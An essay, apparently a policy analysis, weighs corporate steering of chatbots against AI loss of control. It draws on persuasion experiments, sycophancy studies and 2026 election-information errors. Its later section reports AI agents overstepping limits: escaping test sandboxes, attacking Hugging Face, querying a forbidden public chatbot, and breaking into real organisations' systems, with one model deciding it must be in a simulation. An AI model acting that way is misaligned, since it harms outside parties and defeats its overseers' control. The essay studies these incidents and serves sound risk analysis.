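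In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma that models should avoid. This is much milder than China's system, because companies that don't want federal customers can ignore the order, and it doesn't restrict what the public may use. However, training a separate model for the government is expensive, so a company that wants the contracts may adjust the model everybody uses. The order also leaves officials to judge what counts as neutral.

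The danger is therefore only partly "corporate". The company controls the model, but an owner, an employee acting alone, an advertiser or a government may decide what it says. Levine's version of the argument, which includes states, is stronger than those that blame companies alone. As a remedy, more competition would weaken an owner like Musk, but it does little when one regulator must approve every competitor. Giving officials power over slanted answers would create the danger Becca Branum raised, that governments would dictate a chatbot's politics.

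### Safeguards and what they miss

xAI and Anthropic were among the few large companies publishing their system prompts in May 2025, according to *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*, a repost of a report by *The Verge*. Publication lets outsiders spot a new political instruction and replay old prompts, as the *Times* did. But it works only if the company publishes everything. The "politically correct" line that xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts had never appeared in its published prompts, Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and he suggested making it update automatically. In 2026 Convovo's researchers still found extra instructions in some Grok requests that users could not see. And no published prompt can reveal a preference that the company put in through training.

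Political-bias tests can detect the effects of training, but testers disagree about what to measure. OpenAI objects that Convovo's forced choices don't reflect how ChatGPT answers. A comparison with Wikipedia depends on how neutral Wikipedia is. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) cites earlier work which found that both encyclopedias mostly leaned left, with Grokipedia only modestly to the right of Wikipedia. Testing the same chatbot repeatedly avoids some of this disagreement, because a sudden change needs an explanation wherever one thinks the political center lies. Testers would need to include the consumer apps with web search switched on, because Grok's election picks depended heavily on what it found online.

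Public records of changes help only if they are reliable. Grokipedia keeps a log of suggested edits for each article, but DiResta and Robertson found that many edits once marked as accepted were later listed as rejected, even where the text had been added to the article.

*Just Ask for a Table* reports that asking a chatbot to lay out the options in a table, a request of about thirty tokens (word fragments), defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models. But shoppers have to think to ask, and most of the people in Salvi and colleagues' experiment never suspected that the chatbot was selling them anything.

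## Experiments on whether chatbots change what people believe and how they reason

Owners, advertisers and governments can change what a chatbot tells people, but that influences people only if they believe the chatbot. Cory Doctorow argued that advertising companies are much worse at changing minds than they claim, and the same might be true of AI companies. Researchers have now tested chatbots' persuasiveness on more than 80,000 people. A chatbot that openly argues a case changes opinions more than trained human persuaders do, though most of the effect wears off within months. There is less evidence on hidden steering, and even less on how chatbots affect reasoning.

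### What one conversation does

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for nine minutes on average with a model instructed to argue for it, and rated it again. Under typical conditions, they ended up about 9 points closer to the chatbot's position than people who had no such chat. GPT-4o moved people 41% more through conversation than through a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

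An average shift of nine points on a scale may have come from everyone moving a little or a few people moving a lot, so it doesn't mean that nine people in 100 changed sides.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,306 Americans chatted, before the 2024 US election, with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Per 100 people, the group that talked to the pro-Harris chatbot had about three more who said they would vote for Harris, and about two fewer who said they would vote for Trump, than the group that talked to the pro-Trump one. On a 0-to-100 scale of preference between the candidates, the average participant moved 2 or 3 points.

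The effects were larger before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The chatbot's choice of candidate changed support for that candidate by eight to ten percentage points in Canada and six to nine in Poland. Americans had probably already heard so much about Trump and Harris that a chatbot could tell them little new.

David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect" but was substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign ads. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Vargiu and Nai (2025), puts the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. The comparison somewhat favors the chatbots, because the participants had agreed to hold a conversation, whereas a voter can ignore an ad.

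It is less clear how long the American effect lasted. Lin and colleagues compared each person's shift right after the chat with their shift more than a month later, and estimated that about a third of the change remained. But when they compared the two groups again, the remaining difference in candidate preference was too small to distinguish from chance. The pro-Harris chatbot's effect on votes for Harris lasted, at about three in 100, while the effect on votes for Trump disappeared. Fewer people took part in the follow-up, so it could easily have missed a small lasting effect.

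### AI against professional persuaders

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They had AI models and five groups of people argue for British policies in text chats, and offered the best human persuaders prizes of up to £1,000. The groups included debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition and who helped choose the policies.

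| Who argued | Average shift toward the policy, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

During coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's view, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. The coaching narrowed the gap between the debaters and the AI but did not close it.

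Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a person. Some who switched may have moved only from just below the midpoint of the scale to just above it.

The AI's advantage came from volume. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at a human pace and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its checkable factual claims per conversation also fell from about 37 to 12.

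They also tested whether the AI could persuade people to donate money. People who chatted with Claude Opus 4.6 gave Save the Children 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than those who chatted about something unrelated. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity got only 7 pence more. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that giving a few pence to a children's charity, or changing one's mind about a policy, isn't acting against one's own interests. But their prediction looks weaker than it did in 2025, because the AI was clearly better than experts at ordinary persuasion.

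Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political chats. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. These experiments repeat the main 2025 finding with newer models, but they are not an independent replication because several of the same researchers ran both.

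### Training, facts and personal data

The 2025 experiments mainly tested what makes a chatbot persuasive, which matters because companies control only some of the causes. In one test, Hackenburg and colleagues used about 56,000 conversations to train a reward model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's belief. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score. This method raised the effect of a small free model from about 6 points to 9, matching that of a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. It raised the effect of the leading commercial models by less than a point on average.

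An ordinary update can increase a chatbot's persuasiveness more than training it with far more computing power. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted people's views 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, although Hackenburg and colleagues thought the two were about the same size. They estimated that training a model with a hundred times more computing power would add only 3.2 points. They could not see what OpenAI had changed in its training, and the company may not have been trying to make GPT-4o more persuasive.

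Facts were the most effective kind of argument. Hackenburg and colleagues told the models to use one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values. Telling them to provide information produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling them to be persuasive. Each additional factual claim was associated with a further shift of roughly 0.3 points. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* reports that in the election experiments, chatbots that had to avoid facts and evidence lost more than half of their effect in Canada and about 78% in Poland.

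Personal data made little difference to persuasion. Giving a model the participant's initial opinion and reasons, or training it on details such as age and party, added 0.43 points on average and never as much as one point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These results count against the part of the corporate-control argument, drawn from Shoshana Zuboff, that says companies gain influence by knowing a great deal about each person.

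These experiments don't rule out that a chatbot with a long memory of its user could be much more persuasive. The models tested had a few facts about a stranger, while ChatGPT may have a year of someone's worries stored in memory. A chatbot with that much information could pick a better moment to raise a subject, which no experiment with a fixed topic can test. But until someone shows that long memory makes a chatbot much more persuasive, there is better evidence for the danger of one-sided answers given to everybody than for the danger of answers tailored to individuals.

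Making chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to provide information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining every technique that worked would shift people's views by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start. Nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

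The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, whether readers thought the other side had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

A rule against false claims would therefore be worth having, but a company could still do a lot to steer what users believe. Most political issues have enough facts on each side to fill a nine-minute conversation, so a company could have its chatbot mention one side's facts more often.

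### Influence that people don't notice

Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that Lin and colleagues' participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. The corporate-control argument is mostly about people who don't know that an AI is trying to persuade them. The experiments closest to that situation test writing assistants that suggest how to finish a sentence.

Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some used an AI assistant that secretly favored one answer. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that these people were twice as likely as those who wrote without AI to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant. They were also more likely to say afterward that they held the opinion it favored.

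Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others followed this up in March 2026 with two experiments on 2,582 people (abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, 2026). Participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether people with felony convictions should be allowed to vote, according to Science News Explores' *Sneaky*. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that those who used the biased assistant moved toward its position by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, and that they shifted even when they rejected its suggestions.

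Half a point is an eighth of that scale's range, equivalent to 12.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The comparison is rough because the questions and participants were different, but a few unrequested phrases seem to have shifted people's views about as much as a long open argument with a chatbot.

Participants were unaware that their opinions had shifted. Telling them about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. This suggests that warning labels may not protect people. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* offers the plausible explanation that people partly persuade themselves by writing the biased view in their own essays. It also reports that the suggestions shifted opinions more than ready-made arguments for the same view did.

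That explanation also limits what the experiments can tell us about chatbots. Someone who asks ChatGPT about felons' voting rights reads the answer and doesn't have to write anything. In 2025, Jill Fisher and colleagues at the University of Washington tested chatbots' influence more directly. They gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a chatbot that leaned left, leaned right or was neutral, without telling them which, and asked them to form opinions on unfamiliar political topics and divide a city's budget. People given a partisan chatbot moved toward its side, even when it was the opposite of their own. The sample was small, and many participants had no settled opinion because the topics were obscure.

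Hiding an effort to persuade can also weaken it, as it did in the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues. A company that wanted to steer people secretly would probably have a smaller effect per conversation, but could make up for it by having many conversations.

### Conspiracy theories

The same techniques can correct false beliefs. In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, about 2,200 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and explained why, and GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it over three rounds. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker reviewed a sample of the chatbot's claims and found nearly all true. Many psychologists had thought that people hold such beliefs for emotional reasons, so evidence would rarely change their minds.

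This is the best evidence that a persuasive chatbot can be good for its users. The effect faded much less than the effects in the political experiments, perhaps because a specific false claim is easier to answer decisively than a dispute over tax policy.

In later experiments, released in January 2026, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. Arguing for the theory raised belief about as much as arguing against it lowered belief. OpenAI's safeguards did little to stop the model from promoting the theories. Telling it to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting them, and a second conversation could reverse the increase in belief.

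Chatbots therefore don't automatically favor the truth, but telling them to be accurate helps more with conspiracy theories than with most political arguments, because fewer true facts support conspiracy theories. Whether a chatbot debunks or promotes a theory depends on its instructions, which normally come from the company.

### Agreement and overconfidence

A chatbot can also affect people's judgment by agreeing with what they already think. Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models in a study published in *Science* in March 2026. The models affirmed users' positions almost 50% more often than human respondents did, according to The Transmitter. In the experiments, people trusted sycophantic replies more, were more likely to come back for advice, and often described the models as "objective" or "fair". People also became surer that they were in the right in personal disputes and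 less willing to make amends.

In 2025, Steve Rathje and colleagues reported a similar effect in politics from experiments with about 3,300 people. Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot left people with more extreme and more confident opinions. Chatbots that disagreed had the opposite effect, but people enjoyed them less.

These experiments were randomized, so they are good evidence that agreement from a chatbot causes overconfidence, at least for a short time. They also support the distinction between sycophancy and control of belief, because the sycophantic chatbots pushed people further in the direction they already leaned, whereas the biased ones pulled everyone toward the same side. A company can't easily do both to the same person on the same subject. Competition rewards flattery, which is one reason to expect chatbots to divide people more often than they indoctrinate them.

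### Learning, effort and sameness

People who let a chatbot think for them may get worse at thinking, and then be less able to notice when it misleads them. The best evidence for the first effect comes from education. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with math practice, assigned at random by class. Students with a standard chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without one, but scored 17% lower than them on a later exam that no one could use a chatbot for. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of this loss, which suggests that a chatbot's design matters more than whether students use one.

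A smaller trial in 2026 found a similar effect. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, who did the work at Anthropic, had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming tool with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz afterward, those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. The learners were adults studying a different subject, so the similar result is stronger evidence that the effect is real than an exact replication would be. Both trials measured how much people learned about a new subject, so neither shows that using AI damages a person's general ability to reason.

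The studies that get the most attention are weaker. In 2025 researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon surveyed 319 people who used AI at work, and those with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about its output. This may only mean that people check a tool less when they trust it, sometimes with good reason. People are also poor judges of their own critical thinking. The same year, an MIT team led by Nataliya Kosmyna recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays and found weaker connectivity in those who used ChatGPT. People who get help with a task naturally do less of the work, so this isn't necessarily the damage that headlines described. Only 18 of the 54 participants came back for the session in which the groups switched methods.

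Another worry is that chatbots will make everybody's ideas alike. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser tested this in 2024 by having about 300 people write very short stories, some using ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas better on average, especially those by less creative writers, but these stories also resembled one another more. So each writer had a reason to use the AI, even though it made the collection less varied.

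Sameness in short stories is very different from sameness in political thought. However, the experiment shows how a company could narrow the range of ideas people come up with without trying to influence them. If most people get their first ideas from the same two or three models, patterns in those models' output will spread regardless of what the owners want.

### What the experiments leave out

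In the political experiments, participants did not choose what the chatbot argued for. Outside experiments, people mostly ask chatbots about subjects other than politics, and those who do ask about politics choose their own questions. The political chats with the strongest effects lasted about 14 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would argue with a chatbot for that long without being paid.

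Participants also heard only one side, whereas voters hear from friends, newspapers and opposing campaigns. If both campaigns use equally good chatbots, their effects may largely cancel out. Hearing from several sides protects voters less against the companies that supply the chatbots. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone has equal access to the best models, the company that makes them can decide which positions they will argue for. If a model wrote excellent arguments for one side of a referendum and mediocre ones for the other, no single user would notice anything wrong.

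Fading effects are less reassuring for a product people use every day than for a single conversation, because weekly conversations could renew an effect that mostly fades within a few months. Nobody has yet shown whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, or whether people reach a limit or tire of the arguments. Testing this would require exposing people to a deliberately biased chatbot for months, which raises ethical problems.

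### Voters and chatbots in the 2026 midterms

Estimates of how many Americans consulted chatbots before the November 2026 elections vary widely. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports 8%, based on a mid-October survey of 5,273 adults. In a September poll, 21% said they had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) cites another survey in which two in five had looked up election information with AI.

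Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the questions. The lowest figure covers people who said they were using chatbots for this purpose, while the 21% includes people who only planned to use AI. "AI" can also include Google's search summaries, which people often see without asking for them.

In the poll that Labow describes, 10% had used or planned to use AI to decide whom to vote for. This figure makes a rough calculation possible. In Lin and colleagues' American experiment, switching from the pro-Trump chatbot to the pro-Harris one raised Harris's vote by 3.06 points and lowered Trump's by 2.22, which changes the margin between them by the sum of the two. If chatbots had that effect on a tenth of voters, the overall margin would change by

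$$0.10 \times (3.06 + 2.22) \approx 0.5 \text{ points}$$

This compares two extremes, so a company that moved its chatbot from neutral to one side would have about half that effect. If only a third of it lasted until election day, the margin would change by less than 0.1 points. That would be far too small to change the result of most races, though George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by about 0.01 points in 2000. The true effect could be larger, because people who ask a chatbot whom to vote for are presumably less decided than the average participant, or smaller, because hidden steering would have to be subtler than open argument.

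In practice, voters were more likely to run into mistakes. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots and AI search tools on questions taken from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9% could have misled voters, for example by causing them to miss a deadline. On these questions, Claude was wrong one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) includes an example in which Claude gave later registration deadlines for a Michigan district than the real ones.

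The test became national news when NPR published McQue (2026), *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, on 2 November. Anthropic objected that part of the testing used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the ordinary website.

Errors like these are not steering, because a wrong deadline hurts voters of every party and Anthropic gains nothing from it. Testers looking for steering would have to check whether the mistakes consistently helped one side. The election experiments did find one such pattern: models arguing for right-wing candidates made more false claims in all three countries. But those models were instructed to take a side, and the pattern may come from what they learned in training.

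An error can still do more harm than an argument, because a voter who misses the registration deadline because of a chatbot's error can't vote at all, while one it persuades to support a candidate can change their mind again before election day. Gardner also reports that 32% of voting questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

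In NPR's own test, chatbots came closer to steering voters. When reporters pressed five chatbots for recommendations, four listed candidates to vote for. Such lists could influence voters who have never heard of most of the candidates. They would be a bigger concern if they leaned consistently toward one party, as the answers from Grok and GPT did when Tapan Parikh's team forced them to choose.

Schaul and Duncan had six chatbots write more than 3,000 voter guides for addresses across the country. The chatbots made frequent mistakes, often because they cited websites that contained false information and seemed to be partly AI-generated. A campaign or a foreign government could create such sites deliberately, and a voter reading the chatbot's answer couldn't tell the propaganda from an honest mistake.

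## The comparison with loss of control after the incidents of 2026

The persuasion experiments suggest that a company could shift many people's opinions a little. Whether this makes corporate control AI's *main* danger depends on what else could go wrong, and its advocates mostly dismiss loss of control as speculation. That was easier before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents left a test environment and attacked another company. (An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser.)

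### What the companies disclosed

OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls that should have isolated them, compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to target it. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that thousands of agents got out and hundreds joined the attack, which OpenAI discovered on 20 July.

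Kahn reports that OpenAI has since acknowledged dozens of other incidents. Some affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and in others agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images. Luo Yidan (2026) reports in *The Beijing News* that one agent entered a system connected with Australia's public health insurance in June, but OpenAI did not tell the government until September.

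In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the first round of repairs. The company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold. It also extended automated monitoring to all reinforcement learning and all tests with tools for its stronger models, which it estimated added about 20% to the computing cost.

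The repairs did not prevent another escape. On 20 September an agent was trying to work out who had written an article, and it was not permitted to use the live internet. When ordinary searching failed, it found a way to query a public chatbot. Luo writes that a monitor detected this within 15 minutes, but the run did not stop automatically, as it was supposed to, and staff took about two and a half hours to shut it down.

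OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described how persistence had led a model for long tasks to misbehave in ways that the pre-release tests had missed, and how the company had paused internal access to it.

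After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organizations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open. Claude therefore mostly assumed the real targets were part of the exercise.

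Three models responded differently to signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized a real company's system and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it must be in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* that Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

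### How far this is from catastrophe

OpenAI's agents acted against the company's intentions, but people could still shut them down, so this was not yet loss of control. For loss of control to become a catastrophe, agents would have to keep running where their makers could not reach them and defeat everyone who tried to stop them. No company has reported anything close to that. Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and no model copied itself out of the tests.

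Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which means getting a model to do what people intend. That fairly describes tests in which the company gave the model false information. It fits OpenAI's incidents less well, because those models broke through a barrier rather than using access that had been left open. The September escape did far less damage than the July attack, but it is arguably more worrying. The July task was hacking, whereas the September agent was working on a harmless research question and treated the barrier as one more obstacle to finding the answer.

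People can only stop what they notice. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusions, and OpenAI identified many of its incidents only by reviewing old records. An agent that was trying to hide would presumably be harder to find.

AI models also no longer lack the hacking ability needed for loss of control. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classes Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

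*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic nonetheless rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior from Mythos 5.2 as low. In a deliberately weakened test environment, the model used files or credentials from outside that environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic also tested two models released between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 in a simulated replay of the Mythos 5 incident, and found that they did harm less often than Mythos 5 but still at "concerning rates".

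Anthropic is testing its own model here, and such testing is getting harder. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test. Good behavior when a model suspects a test is weaker evidence of how it behaves when it sees no sign of one.

Someone can also rate today's models as low-risk and still be very concerned about later ones. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, judges current models low-risk but personally puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%.

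James O'Sullivan's suspicion that companies talk up superintelligence to look indispensable does not explain these disclosures very well, because OpenAI halted its most valuable work and delayed a product. Luo concludes that the accidents are real and the alarm is sincere, but also points out that the companies now calling for a slowdown are the ones ahead. Rules that slowed everyone could preserve their lead.

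### The sceptical case, a year later

*Are AI existential risks real* (2025), an essay from the Washington think tank Brookings, is a useful test because it makes factual claims that events could contradict. It accepts that a misaligned superintelligence would be extremely dangerous, but argues that such a system is remote, so policymakers and researchers should spend most of their limited time on more urgent harms.

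The argument rested partly on the claim that training ever larger models no longer brought much improvement and that the rapid gains of 2022 and 2023 were over. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, the best model scored 8% in early 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%, with tools, in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms had contributed most to recent progress. The returns from size alone may well have shrunk, but developers found other ways to improve their models.

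The essay also claimed there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of an ordinary technician. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that when staff gave its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. The essay's claim is out of date, although the agents still failed or needed help on more than half of these tasks.

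A third claim, from Brookings, is that AI models are tools that do what people tell them, though Brookings concedes that people may specify the task badly. Its example is an agent in a racing game that learned to circle endlessly for points instead of finishing the race. The July attack fits that description, since the agents had no apparent purpose beyond the test and still attacked a company without being asked to. But Brookings expected the consequences to stay within narrow domains until much more general systems arrived, and the 2026 incidents involved government websites, which are a fairly wide domain.

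Some of the essay's other doubts remain unresolved. In a survey it cites, 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence. Developers have changed their approaches since, so the progress of 2026 doesn't show that those researchers were wrong. The philosopher Shannon Vallor may also be right that language models feel nothing, but this has little bearing on the danger, because an agent doesn't need feelings to break into a computer.

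*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) is closer to the corporate-control argument. El Louadi, a management scholar at the University of Tunis, looked for evidence of each step toward the predicted catastrophe, in which AI keeps improving itself, becomes superintelligent and turns out to be lethally misaligned. In November 2025 El Louadi found none, and called the prediction an ideological distraction from surveillance capitalism and the concentration of computing power.

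The strongest point in this case is that runaway self-improvement has not happened, and that point has mostly held up. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that its own progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. A month later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was less dismissive and called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

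El Louadi's graphs are weaker evidence than they appear. One shows smooth progress with no sudden acceleration, but El Louadi calculated the line from the growth in computing power, using a formula that assumes smooth progress, so it would have shown no acceleration even if there had been one. Another shows annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose sharply. But no model can score above 100%, so gains have to shrink as scores approach it. A model that goes from 88% to 91.6% gains only 3.6 points but makes 30% fewer errors.

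El Louadi also argues that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical of a near-term one. But for most of that time no computer could do any AI research, so believers and sceptics both expected no explosion. Only evidence from the last year or two can help show which side is right.

### Ranking the two dangers

| | Corporate control of information | Loss of control |
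|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Some steering already happens | Escapes have happened; guesses about a catastrophe run from negligible to above 10% |
| Severity | Worse public decisions, perhaps for decades | Up to human extinction |
| Reversibility | Good while courts, elections and competitors still work | Good for an escape, none for extinction |
| Present evidence | Grok's altered answers, experiments on persuasion | Agents that left tests and entered real systems |
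| Who can act | Users, journalists, competitors, courts, legislators | Mostly developers, and governments that can inspect them |

Corporate control of information ranks as the greater danger on present evidence, but loss of control ranks higher on severity and permanence. The overall ranking therefore depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which is the question people disagree about most.

Invented numbers can show how much depends on it. Count a decade of badly distorted public information as one unit of harm, and suppose there is a 50% chance of it. Suppose a loss-of-control catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad and has probability $p$. The two dangers have equal expected harm when

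$$0.5 \times 1 = p \times 1{,}000$$

so $p$ is 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

| Assumed chance of catastrophe | Expected harm from loss of control | Expected harm from corporate control | Larger danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 0.5 | Corporate control |
| 0.05% | 0.5 | 0.5 | Equal |
| 1% | 10 | 0.5 | Loss of control |
| 10% | 100 | 0.5 | Loss of control |

The assumed severity matters just as much. If the catastrophe were only ten times as bad as the distorted information, the tipping point would be 5%, and someone who put the chance at 1% would rank corporate control first. But few people would call extinction only ten times as bad as a decade of poor public debate. With a ratio of 1,000 or more, anyone who ranks corporate control first must be confident that the chance of catastrophe is below one in 2,000, and nobody has evidence for that much confidence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash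 Kapoor refuse to estimate the chance because there are no similar past events, but that reason counts against tiny estimates as much as large ones.

Sceptics can fairly object that this kind of arithmetic puts any imagined disaster ahead of other risks if we assume it is terrible enough. It would be foolish to reorganize society around a one-in-a-billion guess. The objection was more persuasive when loss of control existed only in thought experiments. The 2026 incidents don't establish the value of $p$, but they show that capable agents sometimes cross boundaries in pursuit of a task, which is one of the steps the sceptics doubted.

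The choice of which danger to work on first also depends on how much the work would reduce each one, not just on which is larger. Suppose a program of independent chatbot testing cut the chance of badly distorted information from 50% to 45%. That would prevent 0.05 units of expected harm. A program against loss of control would match it by cutting $p$ by just 0.005 percentage points, but only if somebody knows how to achieve that reduction. El Louadi rates the tractability of superintelligence misalignment as "near-zero", and if that were right, the effort should go to corporate control. The fall from 39% to 3.1% in Anthropic's tests suggests that developers can at least reduce misbehavior in present models. Whether the same methods would work on much more capable models is unknown.

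Outsiders can do much more about corporate steering than about loss of control. Reporters measured the slant in Grok's answers without needing permission, but people outside OpenAI can watch its training runs only if the company lets them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations, including METR and Transluce, that the company has let in to evaluate its models and safeguards. So for now, preventing a model from escaping depends largely on the same few companies whose power worries the critics.

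### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harm

El Louadi argues that talk of existential risk diverts money and policy attention, helps the dominant companies shape regulation, and makes the public accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. People in all groups worried more about present harms than about catastrophe. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Gilardi concluded that public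 debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

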